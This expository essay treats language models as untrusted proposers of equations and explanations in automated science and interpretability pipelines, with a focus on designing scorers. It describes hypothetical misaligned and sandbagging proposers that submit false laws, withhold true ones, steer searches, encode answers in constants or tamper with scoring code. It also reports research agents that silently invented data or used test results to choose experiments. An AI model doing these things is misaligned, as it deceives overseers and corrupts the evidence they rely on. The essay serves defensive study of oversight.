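# Language models as untrusted proposers of explanations: what scoring can and cannot guarantee

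## How propose-and-score pipelines work and what could go wrong with the proposer

A propose-and-score pipeline is an automated procedure for explaining measured data. A language model, the *proposer*, suggests an explanation. A separate procedure, the *scorer*, checks how well that explanation predicts measurements, and the pipeline keeps or discards the explanation based on the result. The scorer may be a few lines of arithmetic or a second language model. Researchers use these pipelines to look for equations in scientific data and to work out what the parts of a neural network compute.

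Propose-and-score pipelines rely on explanations being easier to check than to find. Finding a formula that fits a table of numbers is NP-hard in general, but checking a given formula against the table is quick. If the check is good enough, it should not matter much whether the formula came from a physicist, a random search or a language model that nobody has reason to trust. A proposer is *untrusted* when its users treat it as possibly working against them, whether or not it is. Scoring might let them use a capable model's suggestions without first settling that question. How well this works depends on the details of the propose-and-score loop.

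### The loop, when the explanation is an equation

*LLM-SR*, by Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), is an early propose-and-score pipeline for finding equations that fit measured data, such as the growth rate of *E. coli* at various temperatures and acidities. The language model reads a description of the problem and its variables, then writes a short Python function, called a skeleton, with blanks in place of the constants. A standard numerical optimizer fills the blanks with the values that best fit the data. The score is the negative mean squared error, so higher is better. Skeletons that beat the current best go into a store, and the next prompt includes two examples from it so the model can build on what has worked. In the experiments, the model wrote four skeletons per prompt for about 2,500 rounds.

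Removing either the optimizer or the feedback made LLM-SR far less accurate on one test problem, an invented oscillator. The full system, using GPT-3.5, reached a normalized error of about 0.0000002, where zero is perfect and one is no better than guessing the average. The error rose to 0.378 when the model had to write the constants itself, and to 0.101 when it sampled equations without the refinement loop. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the method is still the common one. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (Wang, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) describes it as proposing, scoring and selecting the top-ranked hypotheses until the search converges or the budget runs out.

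The optimizer limits an untrusted proposer's control, since the model chooses only the form and the constants come from the data. Feedback returns some of that control by letting the model make *adaptive proposals*, choosing each one based on how the previous ones scored. In principle, the model can learn what kinds of proposals pass.

It also matters which parts of the pipeline see which data. During its search, LLM-SR scored candidates on the same observations that the optimizer had fitted, and it kept separate test sets for the final comparison. *Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the data further. Its search uses only a fitting set. After the search, a fixed rule picks one equation from the candidates, and only then can the system read a second set, the selection set. On some benchmarks the rule minimizes n log(MSE)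 + k log n, where MSE is the mean squared error, n the number of observations and k the size of the formula, so a longer formula is chosen only if it is sufficiently more accurate. An external scorer then grades the chosen equation on a test set that no other part of the system reads. The test set, unlike the fitting set, is *held-out data* in the sense that an untrusted proposer requires, meaning measurements that the scorer uses and that the proposer has not seen and could not influence.

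With this arrangement, Li and colleagues' system solved 79.1% of the problems in LSR-Synth, a collection of equations that mix textbook terms with invented ones. A problem counts as solved if the prediction falls within 1% of the true value at every test point. The collection comes from *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which rates a formula both on its fit to the data and on whether it has the same form as the true equation once the constants are removed. It keeps these ratings separate because two formulas can have the same form but predict different values, or the reverse. The 79.1% is a *data-fit score*, a measure of how well predictions match measured values, so it doesn't show how many of the formulas had the right form.

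### The loop, when the explanation is a sentence

In interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, the explanation is often an English phrase. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this form in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. A neuron is a single unit of a network, with a numerical value, its activation, at each token (a word or piece of a word) the network reads. They showed GPT-4 passages on which a neuron of the older model GPT-2 was active and asked it for a short explanation, something like "words about returning or going back". GPT-4 then used the explanation to guess the neuron's activation at each token of further text. The score was the correlation between the guessed and true activations.

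OpenAI reported in its announcement of the work that a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. It also warned that even a high-scoring explanation describes a correlation and might fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Later work moved from neurons to *features*, which are directions in a network's activity. They are found by a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that represents the activity using only a few features at a time. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced less compute-intensive ways to score explanations of these features. In *detection*, the scoring model reads whole passages and uses the explanation to predict which ones activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it reads passages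 with certain tokens marked and judges which markings are correct. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an agent repeatedly forms, tests and refines hypotheses about a feature, ranking them by scores that include detection and fuzzing.

An equation is easier to reason about than an English phrase, because anyone can compute what the equation predicts. A phrase has no constants to fit, and it makes no predictions until a reader interprets it. The score therefore depends on the reader as well as the phrase, and in the original set-up the same model wrote and read the phrase. High scores are also weaker evidence than they look, since *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident explanations.

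### A law for one attention head

Take a small language model and one of its attention heads. A head is a component that sets how much each token draws on each earlier token. For every such pair it computes a number, the attention score, by multiplying a vector derived from the later token with a vector derived from the earlier one and rescaling; a further step turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Suppose someone runs the model on several thousand texts, records the score s for every pair of tokens, and locks a portion of the texts away. The proposer works from the rest and comes back with a law:

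$$\hat{s} = a\,e^{-d/\tau} + b\,r$$

Here ŝ is the predicted score, d is the distance between the two tokens, counted in tokens, and r is 1 if the later token repeats the earlier one and 0 otherwise. The optimizer fits three constants: a is the strength of the pull towards nearby tokens, τ is the distance over which that pull shrinks to about 37% of its size, and b is the bonus for repetition. With a = 4, τ = 5 and b = 3, a different word five tokens back gets a predicted score of about 1.5, and a repeated word at the same distance gets about 4.5. Fifty tokens back, the distance term is close to zero, so a repeated word gets about 3.

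The proposer would normally also attach a verbal description, called the *gloss*, such as "this head looks for nearby words and for earlier copies of the current word". Only the formula yields numbers that a scorer can compare with s.

For the comparison the usual choice is normalized mean squared error, which Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues define on the test data as

$$\mathrm{NMSE} = \frac{\sum_i (\hat{s}_i - s_i)^2}{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}$$

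where i runs over the held-out pairs and s̄ is the average of their measured scores. The top adds up the law's squared errors; the bottom adds up the errors of someone who ignores the text and always guesses the average. If four measured scores are 4, 2, 1 and 1 and the law predicts 3.5, 2, 1.5 and 1, the top is 0.5, the bottom is 6 and the NMSE is about 0.08. In other words, the law accounts for some 92% of the variation. A value above 1 means the law does worse than the constant guess.

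This head and its numbers are invented, but the form of the law has precedents. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) reports that when text is rearranged, some heads keep attending to the same position, some follow the tokens to their new positions, and some mix the two. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) fits the weight a head gives to each example in a prompt as a sum of three terms, for the example's score, position and similarity.

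The closest real pipeline is in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026). They gave a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, a summary of one head's strongest attention weights on some children's stories and asked for a Python program that predicts the head's whole attention pattern from the text alone. The score is the overlap between the predicted and real patterns, from 0 to 1. The model then saw where its program did best and worst and wrote one revision, and the pipeline kept whichever version scored better on held-out text. For about $150, they obtained a program for each of 1,664 heads in four models. Besides measuring fit, they replaced the heads with the programs and measured how much the network's performance suffered.

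### Honest, misaligned and sandbagging proposers

A proposer can submit bad explanations even when it has no ulterior aim. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, look for laws in the data behind 118 problems from current research. They rated each law on held-out fit and separately on a checklist of scientific requirements. When two models' laws for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting law scored higher on the checklist only 53.6% of the time (counting ties on the checklist as half), barely above chance. One model's best-fitting formula for a nuclear-physics problem contained a resonance peak that does not exist. Some submissions also failed a check for hidden flexibility, such as lookup tables or too many fitted constants. The share that failed ranged from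 zero for DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash to 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, with GPT-6 at 0.8%.

Honest proposers also miss good explanations, so any test for bad faith has to account for ordinary error. Huang and colleagues found that weaker models generated laws as good as the leading models' but then submitted worse ones. In Hayes and colleagues' study of GPT-2 attention heads, the program written for a head was the best available for that head in only 4.2% of cases. In the rest, a program the pipeline had written for another head fit better.

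A *misaligned* proposer, as the term is used here, works towards getting a false explanation accepted. Suppose the head responds to repeated words and the proposer aims to make its users believe otherwise. It could submit a formula that depends only on distance and describe it as "attends to nearby words". With thirty constants, the formula would be flexible enough to track the distances at which repeated words happen to fall in the fitting texts. Repeated words fall at other distances in the held-out texts, so the formula should do visibly worse there.

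*Sandbagging* is "strategic underperformance on an evaluation" (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025, *AI Sandbagging*). In a propose-and-score pipeline, a sandbagging proposer withholds better explanations than the ones it submits. For example, it notices that repetition matters but submits only the distance term by itself and a few clumsier variants. The scorer correctly gives them all poor scores, and the log looks like the record of a diligent search that failed. A model can combine this with the previous strategy, because withholding the true law makes it easier for a false one to win when the pipeline simply keeps the best candidate it has seen.

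### Soundness and completeness

Complexity theory has a ready vocabulary for this situation. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), which traces the idea to work by Goldwasser and colleagues in 1985, describes a trustworthy *verifier* with limited computing power who questions a more powerful but untrustworthy *prover*. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, state the two properties such an exchange should have. Write L for the set of true claims, P for a prover and x for a claim:

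- Completeness: there exists a P such that, for every x in L, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: for every P and every x outside L, the verifier accepts with probability at most ε_s.

The error rates ε_c and ε_s are small constants, at most one third, and repeating the exchange can shrink them. For an untrusted proposer, the important part of each line is its beginning. Soundness applies to every prover, including hostile ones, but completeness means only that *some* prover would succeed, and the proposer being used may not be that prover.

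In one example, a prover claims that two graphs (networks of dots and lines) differ in structure. The verifier secretly picks one of them, scrambles the labels on its dots and asks which graph it was. If the graphs do differ, a strong enough prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from labeling, the prover can only guess, and even the best liar passes twenty rounds only about once in a million tries. But if the graphs differ and the prover deliberately answers at random, the verifier rejects the claim, and its record looks the same as if the graphs had matched. The verifier therefore learns nothing about the graphs from the rejection, even though the protocol worked as designed.

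For explanations, a scorer has *soundness* if it rejects bad explanations, whoever proposes them, and *completeness* if it accepts good explanations when someone proposes them. A misaligned proposer tries to get bad explanations accepted, which a sound scorer prevents. A sandbagging proposer withholds good explanations, which neither property prevents, because completeness only covers explanations that someone proposes. The analogy to the graph protocol is imperfect because that protocol comes with a proof of its error rate and a data-fit score does not, so users have to establish the score's soundness by other means.

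Even when a prover is trying to convince the verifier, its failure is only weak evidence that the claim is false. Every claim in Shu and colleagues' benchmark is true, but GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the verifier of 62 of 100 on average within the limits on time and tools. In eight of the forty multi-round cases, it had identified the right method but failed for some other reason.

### What each failure costs

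Accepting a false explanation can cause harm even if nobody makes another mistake. Someone who accepts the distance-only formula, for example, will expect repetition to have no effect on the head, and may remove the head, edit it or vouch for the model on that basis.

Withholding a law wastes the computation spent on the search, but it does harm mainly when users treat "nothing was found" as evidence that there is nothing to find. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the proposer is to find a law and report it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a simple law for the head exists, the scorer never accepts a false law, and an honest proposer finds an existing law 80% of the time. If the proposer is honest, an empty search lowers the probability that a law exists from 50% to 17%. If there is a 50% chance that the proposer would withhold whatever it found, the probability falls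 only to 38%. If it would certainly withhold, the probability stays at 50% and the empty search provides no evidence. Users cannot easily find out which case they are in. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which testers could not reliably tell sandbagging models from benign ones.

This harm can also occur when the pipeline succeeds. If the distance term alone scores high enough, the pipeline accepts a formula that is correct in what it covers. A reader may again mistake the absence of repetition from the accepted laws for evidence that repetition plays no part.

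A false acceptance does harm on its own, so it makes sense for someone running such a pipeline to start with soundness. This means setting the conditions under which a score can replace trust in the proposer, checking that the score really depends on the explanation, and keeping the score valid when the proposer makes hundreds of attempts and sees the results. Once the score is dependable, the next step is to test whether the proposer is holding back. Even with an honest proposer and a sound scorer, several explanations may fit the same data equally well, and the gloss may make claims that the scored data do not cover. Users need to work through both problems before they can decide what to rely on an accepted explanation for.

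## Setting conditions under which a score can replace trust

### The case for trusting only the checker

Anyone who can follow a mathematical proof can check it without knowing whether its author is honest. Joar Skalse's post *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* contrasts this with a suggested chess move, which a person can accept only if they are good at chess or trust both the skill and the motives of the player who suggested it. Many outputs of neural networks are like chess moves, so Skalse suggests having the network write a readable program to do the task instead. For example, a language model asked directly for medical advice might recommend homeopathy in response to some prompt that nobody thought to test. If it writes explicit rules for giving advice, people may be able to verify that no input leads to homeopathy, and can then rely on the rules without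 trusting the model.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want powerful hardware to run only programs that come with a machine-checkable proof of meeting a stated specification. An AI may write the program and the proof, but not the proof-checker. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Checking one is much easier. A checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. However capable or hostile the AI is, it cannot get a false theorem past a correct checker. Humans would remain responsible for the specification, with AI assistance. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so a program with a valid proof can still be unsafe if the specification is wrong.

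It seems possible to check a formula for an attention head without trusting the model that proposed it, because the formula's predictions are right or wrong regardless of who wrote it. If checking those predictions is enough, users who switch to a more capable proposer can keep the same scorer and don't have to assess the new model's honesty from scratch.

Commenters on the post doubted that every task has a readable program, since intelligent behavior may be too messy. Skalse answered that interpretability research would then fail as well. Similarly, some heads may follow no short law. A sound scorer would reject every explanation proposed for such a head, which is disappointing but safe.

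Another of Skalse's replies raises a more serious difficulty. It concedes that the model must at least be willing to write code without backdoors its users cannot detect. Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish proof from evidence and warn that an adversary can easily fake evidence. A data-fit score is evidence, because it comes from a finite number of measurements and cannot rule out an exception elsewhere. It can still carry a mathematical guarantee, and the assumptions behind that guarantee are what an adversary would have to break.

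### What a score on fresh samples guarantees

A fixed explanation f, such as the law for the attention head with its constants already fitted, has a loss ℓᵢ on each sample i, from 0 (a perfect prediction) to 1 (the worst possible). Squared errors have no upper limit, so for attention scores one could use min((ŝ − s)²/4, 1), which gives every error of 2 or more a loss of 1. The true loss L is the average over the whole population of texts from which the samples come. Nobody can measure L, so the scorer measures L̂, the average over n samples.

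Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far L̂ is likely to be from L. The proof is short enough to show where it uses its assumptions. For any λ > 0,

$$P(\hat L - L \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; e^{-\lambda n \varepsilon} \prod_{i=1}^{n} E\left[e^{\lambda(\ell_i - L)}\right] \;\le\; e^{-\lambda n \varepsilon + n\lambda^2/8}$$

The product in the middle requires independent samples, because only then does the average of a product equal the product of the averages. The last step requires losses between 0 and 1, for which each factor is at most e^(λ²/8). Choosing λ = 4ε makes the right-hand side as small as possible, namely e^(−2nε²). The same argument covers errors in the other direction, so

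$$P(|\hat L - L| \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To keep this probability at or below δ, users need

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a margin of ε = 0.02 and a failure probability of δ = 0.01, the numerator is ln 200 ≈ 5.30 and the denominator is 0.0008, which gives 6,623 samples. Halving ε quadruples this number, but reducing δ a hundredfold, to 0.0001, raises it only to about 12,400.

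This derivation doesn't depend on the proposer's intentions or ability. All the randomness comes from drawing the samples, so every proposer faces the same odds once it has committed to a formula.

The result gives soundness, meaning that the scorer is unlikely to accept a bad law. Suppose users call a law bad if its true loss exceeds 0.10, and the scorer accepts only laws with a measured loss of at most 0.08. With 6,623 samples, a bad law passes only if its measured loss is more than 0.02 too low, which has a probability of at most 0.005. This is half of δ because only errors in one direction matter. The scorer is also complete for laws with a true loss of 0.06 or less, accepting each with a probability of at least 0.995. For laws with a true loss between 0.06 and 0.10, it offers no such guarantee of acceptance or rejection.

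Users can easily miscount n. A text of 200 tokens contains 19,900 pairs of tokens, three times as many as the formula requires, but these pairs are far from independent because they share a topic, an author and many of the same words. The safe approach is to average the loss over all the pairs in a text and count each text as one sample. The guarantee above then requires 6,623 held-out texts.

An average can also hide rare failures. Suppose a law is completely wrong on texts containing a particular name but accurate on all others, and the name occurs in one in 500 texts. The exception adds at most 0.002 to the true loss, a tenth of the margin. This is the statistical counterpart of the backdoor in Skalse's concession. The guarantee still holds, but it doesn't help someone who cares about texts with that name. Finding such an exception requires reading the law, which is one reason to insist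 on laws short enough to read.

Finally, the derivation covers only a single explanation, fixed before the draw. The guarantee weakens when a proposer can submit many explanations and see each score.

### How the assumptions fail, and what enforces them

The guarantee needs samples independent of the proposal, honest measurements, a loss that measures what users want, and scoring code that the proposer cannot alter. A hostile proposer would attack one of these conditions, because it cannot invalidate Hoeffding's inequality.

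Independence fails if the proposer has seen the samples. Hiding the file may not prevent this, because a proposer that can run code can compute the attention scores itself if the small language model and the collection of texts are both public. A stronger arrangement is to have the proposer submit its final law first, then draw new texts from a large collection using a random seed generated after the submission. Even if the proposer knows the collection, it cannot tailor the law to the texts that will be drawn.

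The pipeline can also break independence without the proposer causing it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research from the idea to the finished paper. To rule out memorized answers, they invented a task in which the systems had to learn a hidden rule for classifying strings of colored shapes. Neither system used the test data during training. In both, however, the mechanism that chose which experiments to report had access to the test results and favored experiments that did well on the test, even when their training or validation results were weak. A score that has influenced the selection is biased upward, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it. Keeping the test set out of both the search and the selection, as Li and colleagues did, avoids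 this problem.

Honest measurement depends on who produces the numbers. A proposer that writes or runs the recording code could record the wrong head, or drop the texts on which its law does badly without reporting it. Luo and colleagues found milder versions of this in both systems, which occasionally made up synthetic datasets or used only part of the supplied data and did not mention it in their papers, though nobody had asked them to cheat. To prevent this, users can record the scores with their own code, keep the raw records, and remeasure a few randomly chosen texts with an independent method.

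Auditing afterwards is a weaker safeguard than the simpler measure of keeping the proposer away from the data. When Luo and colleagues gave a language-model auditor only the finished papers, it classified runs as flawed or sound with 51% accuracy, close to chance. With the logs and code as well, its accuracy rose to 74%. This is a good reason to keep logs, but an auditor that is wrong about a quarter of the time cannot replace keeping the data from the proposer.

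The guarantee applies to whatever loss users choose, even a poor one. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark problem, based on the formula for relativistic mass, that shows how a poor choice can mislead. Only one input, x, varies in the data, and the exact answer, 1/√(1 − 1/x²), hardly changes over most of the range. Accuracy is the share of test points at which the prediction falls within 10% of the true value. The formula 0.99 + 0.94/x³ achieved a perfect accuracy of 1, although it has the wrong form and a normalized error of 0.385, which means it misses more than a third of the variation. Even a sloping straight line achieved 0.993. More samples would only have increased confidence in these scores. People have to choose the loss, and they should do so before the proposer submits anything, with some idea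 of what a useless formula would score.

The scoring code is most exposed when the explanation is a program. If the scorer runs the proposer's Python code inside its own process, the code can open the file of held-out values or replace the function that computes the error. Users can prevent this by running the program in isolation, without access to files or a network, so that only the inputs go in and only a list of numbers comes out. A separate program then compares those numbers with the measurements. This follows Tegmark and Omohundro's rule about the proof-checker, and a data-fit scorer can be even shorter than their proof-checker. The code that draws the samples and records the measurements needs the same protection, because an adversary can also falsify the result there.

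### Deciding what the proposer may hand over

Much of this enforcement depends on the interface between the proposer and the rest of the pipeline. The narrowest interface accepts only a single formula built from a fixed list of variables and operations. A small parser reads the formula, and the scorer computes the predictions itself. Such a formula cannot open files, and a limit on its length leaves little room for an exception about one rare name. Arbitrary Python can express much more, and some attention heads may need it. LLM-SR and Hayes and colleagues' pipeline for attention heads both use it, but users then have to isolate the program and read it for special cases. Restricting the grammar reduces completeness, because the scorer can never accept a true law that the grammar cannot express.

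Having a numerical optimizer set the constants improves accuracy, as LLM-SR's results showed, and also keeps the proposer from hiding answers in them. A proposer that had some of the answers could otherwise encode them in the digits of one long constant and include operations to decode them, so that a short formula would work as a lookup table. An optimizer given only the fitting data cannot encode those answers for the proposer. Limiting the number of constants and rounding them to a few digits before scoring further reduces the information they can carry.

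Users should also choose the data and the target themselves. If the proposer picks the texts for the attention head, it can pick lists of unrelated words. Almost nothing repeats in such lists, so a law based on distance alone will score well. Even systems that aren't trying to inflate their scores tend to choose badly. Luo and colleagues offered their two systems twenty datasets under random five-letter names, together with the best previous score on each, and asked them to pick four. The systems tended to pick either the easy datasets, which had high previous scores, or the first few on the list. They did not favor datasets on which their own methods did well. They also sometimes replaced the user's metric with a different one. Neither behavior showed evidence of a deliberate attempt to look good, but an untrusted proposer could make the same choices on purpose, and users could not tell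 the difference from the log.

Users should fix the rule for the final selection in advance, such as Li and colleagues' scoring formula, which weighs error against length. A language model that picks the winner can prefer a candidate because it looks familiar, or for reasons the model does not disclose.

The remaining choice is whether to show the scorer the proposer's commentary. Commentary can't affect a score computed by arithmetic, but it may influence a language model. For example, a proposer could write that its law is well established and that the poor fit reflects noise in the data. When the explanation is an English phrase, the scorer has to read some of the proposer's words, so users can only limit the length and remove anything that argues for a high score. They can still read the full commentary themselves after scoring.

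### Five ways to divide the work

Xie and colleagues compared several of these arrangements. They divided equation discovery into choosing where to search, generating formulas, and deciding which to keep. They assigned these jobs to either a language model (GPT-5.1) or numerical procedures. For numerical search they used PySR, a symbolic-regression program that evolves formulas by mutating and recombining them while fitting the constants.

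In the recommended arrangement, the model is a *search controller*. In each round it names up to five input variables, a set of permitted operations, and a maximum depth for the formulas. It can also define up to three combined variables and three operations of its own. A fixed procedure removes anything invalid or unsafe, PySR searches within these limits, and numerical thresholds determine which formulas count as successes. As an *equation author*, the model writes the formulas itself, and an optimizer fits at most eight constants in each. As a *candidate decider*, the model sets the limits for PySR's search and makes the final choice of formulas. The other two arrangements are extremes: *full-stack* systems, represented by LLM-SR and the related DrSR, in which the model runs most of the process, and PySR with no language model.

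The main test used 74 physics equations from AI-Feynman, a benchmark based on the Feynman lectures. Each method received at most 500 data points per equation. The controller, author and decider fitted formulas on half of these points and got their feedback from the other half. All final scores came from separate test data. The table gives averages over the 74 equations. Accuracy is again the share of predictions within 10% of the true value.

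| Arrangement | Accuracy | NMSE | Tokens per equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search controller | 0.958 | 0.034 | 91,273 |
| Candidate decider | 0.952 | 0.030 | 102,527 |
| PySR alone | 0.922 | 0.104 | none |
| Equation author | 0.892 | 0.387 | 449,627 |
| Full-stack: LLM-SR | 0.892 | 0.051 | 2,208,135 |
| Full-stack: DrSR | 0.665 | 0.169 | 2,835,147 |

Steering the search takes far fewer tokens than writing the equations. The controller used 4.1% as many tokens as LLM-SR and 3.2% as many as DrSR, because a short list of variables and operations takes much less text than thousands of candidate programs.

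The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Some of the equations were trivial in the form used. One multiplies μ by N, but the data evidently held N at 1, and all six systems returned just μ. PySR run on its own may also have had fewer iterations to search, since its listed settings allow 200, while the controller could run ten rounds of 100 to 500 each.

Xie and colleagues also describe the controller as more stable than the decider, with significantly lower variance between runs. But the variation they report is the spread in accuracy across the 74 equations, 0.165 for the controller and 0.183 for the decider, which shows how unevenly each arrangement did on easy and hard problems. Measuring stability would require running the same problem several times. The decider's average error was slightly lower than the controller's. The small gap in tokens between the two is also doubtful, because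 the detailed results repeat the same token counts for several equations.

The seven harder tasks separate the methods more clearly. These are the accuracies:

| Task | Controller | Decider | Author | LLM-SR | PySR alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reaction rate | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.222 |
| Wave interference | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.878 | 1.000 | 0.831 |
| Quantum oscillator temperature | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
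| Bacterial growth | 0.138 | 0.358 | 0.048 | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| Oscillator 1 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.974 |
| Oscillator 2 | 0.999 | 0.328 | 0.858 | 0.999 | 0.581 |
| Stress and strain | 0.921 | 0.838 | 0.492 | 0.814 | 0.703 |

The methods in which the model writes the equations did well on familiar forms and poorly on unusual ones, such as those for bacterial growth. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the model's reliance on memorized formulas. DrSR, the weakest system on the 74 equations, got both oscillator problems entirely right.

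The decider equals or beats the controller in accuracy on five of the seven tasks. The controller has a higher average (0.86 against 0.79) only because of the second oscillator task, and without it the decider is slightly ahead. The decider fails on that task, where the true law includes a driving force that varies with time, 0.3 sin t, but its final formula does not include time. Xie and colleagues blame the model's insensitivity to small numerical differences. This is plausible, but it is one result on one task, and the decider also ran without the final simplification step that the controller had.

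The experiment is therefore good evidence that steering takes fewer resources than writing equations, but weak evidence that numerical selection is more accurate than a language model's. The case for numerical selection in an untrusted pipeline does not depend on its accuracy advantage, because a fixed threshold leaves a dishonest model nothing to influence at that stage.

### Steering a search away from a law

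Xie and colleagues tested a fallible model, not a hostile one. None of their arrangements faced a model that was trying to get a false formula accepted or a true one overlooked. Their mathematical analysis does identify where a hostile controller would have its opportunity. Let f* be the best formula in the full search space and f̂ the one that the pipeline returns. Up to constant factors,

$$L(\hat f) - L(f^*) \;\lesssim\; B + \sqrt{\frac{C + \Lambda + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \eta$$

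The *pruning bias*, B, is the loss of the best formula within the controller's limits minus the loss of the best formula overall. The square root is the error from having only n data points; C measures how varied the permitted formulas are, and Λ accounts for using the data to choose the limits. The last term, η, is the extra loss from stopping the search before it finds the best permitted formula. Tighter limits reduce C and usually η, which is the benefit of steering, but they can increase B.

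For the attention head, a hostile controller only has to leave the repetition variable r off the list. If the best law using distance and repetition has a true loss of 0.05, and the best law using distance alone has a true loss of 0.20, then B is 0.15. PySR searches thoroughly within its limits and returns a distance-only law, and the scorer correctly measures a loss of about 0.20. This measurement estimates L(f̂) and contains no information about L(f*), so the score can't show that a better law was excluded.

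Some details of the design would make this easier. The same model chooses the limits, reviews the candidates and writes the summary of past results that guides the next round. The reviews are supposed to be advisory, but in the early rounds a formula needs both good numbers and a minimum review score to count as a success, which gives the model a veto. Once a set of limits has produced the best formula so far, the system allows only small changes to those limits. This stops a fallible model from moving far from limits that have worked, but it could also keep the search near a bad starting point that a hostile model chose.

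Users can easily close some of these openings by supplying the list of variables themselves and removing the model's veto. They can also run PySR without the model's limits and compare the results, which uses no tokens. On the 74 equations, PySR alone came within four percentage points of the controller's accuracy, so on problems of that kind the comparison would often reveal that the model had steered the search badly. The check is weaker on difficult problems, since PySR alone averaged 0.62 on the seven harder tasks against the controller's 0.86. A held-out score cannot prove that a formula is close to the best available, which takes a different kind of test.

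### Doing without a language model

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) extract programs from a neural network without using a language model, which they can do because they designed the network for this purpose. Their Discrete Transformer stores each intermediate result as a single number, whereas an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind language models, spreads its results over many overlapping directions. Its attention heads can only copy numbers from one position to another, and its arithmetic units normally take two inputs each. Early in training, each head and unit draws on a mixture of possible inputs. Gradually lowering a temperature setting from 10 to 0.1 during training turns these mixtures into definite choices.

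The extraction tests two hypotheses about each head. One is that the head always looks the same number of positions back, and the procedure accepts it if enough of the head's attention falls at a single distance. The other is that the head finds the largest or smallest value in a recent window, which the procedure checks by comparing the head's choices with the true extremes. PySR finds a formula for each arithmetic unit. Starting from the output, the procedure then replaces each intermediate result with its formula until only the original inputs remain. For a network trained to report whether two successive bits differ, the program simplifies to

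$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$$

which equals 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1, and otherwise 0.

The extracted programs reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, and 0.98 and 0.99 on two more. The clear failures were a division task, at 0.67, and a physics task called "magnetic", at 0.02. The method also recovered accurate programs for five tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average and a damped oscillator. Extraction took from a few minutes to several tens of minutes.

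These results do not carry over to the heads of an existing language model, which were not trained to make definite choices. The main experiments used networks of one or two layers, and Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules PySR's operations could not express. People also have to supply the hypotheses. Neither of the two standard patterns suited a task that involved looking up a value by its key, so the researchers added a third by hand.

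Users studying an ordinary head can still use the general approach by listing candidate terms, such as distance, repetition and punctuation, and running a numerical search that combines them into a law for the attention score. Such a search cannot omit repetition in order to mislead them. It can miss a law that depends on an unlisted term, but anyone can read the list. If the search finds nothing, that is evidence only against laws built from the listed terms, and only within the range it searched.

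## Testing whether the score depends on the explanation

A large held-out sample brings the measured score close to the true one, but it doesn't show why the score is high. If the explanation is a formula, there is little doubt about the reason, because the predictions come from the formula alone. If it is an English phrase, a language model has to turn it into predictions, and that model also sees the test passages. If the passages give away the answers, the model can score well with any phrase or without one.

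### Scoring well without the explanation

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured how much test passages reveal about the answers. Much of the data came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features of language models with their explanations and scores. Many of these scores come from fuzzing, in which the scoring model judges marked tokens. In passages where the feature is active, Neuronpedia's code marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's highest. In each inactive passage, it marks the average number of active tokens per active passage, rounded up. Many active tokens fall below the 30% threshold, so inactive passages have more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in active passages.

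A simple rule can exploit this by answering "no" if a passage has exactly the fixed number of marks and "yes" otherwise. Chen compared this rule with the stored scores on 500 random features of GPT-2 small, using *balanced accuracy*. This is the average of the share of active passages that get a "yes" and the share of inactive ones that get a "no", so guessing gives 0.5. The rule reached 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

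Chen supplied the rule's fixed number, which gave it some advantage. A version without that number answered "no" to the passages with the most marks in each run. It scored 0.902 on 500 further features, compared with 0.844 for the models. The result was inconclusive on a small set of runs for Gemma 2, a newer model. Neuronpedia had not kept the marks, so Chen reconstructed them with a published version of the scoring code, which also reproduced the stored order of the passages.

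Besides the marks, a token's position also helps predict its activation. Neuronpedia crops most active passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the strongest activation falls on the ninth token 91.3% of the time. Predicting 1 for that token and 0 for all others gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations.

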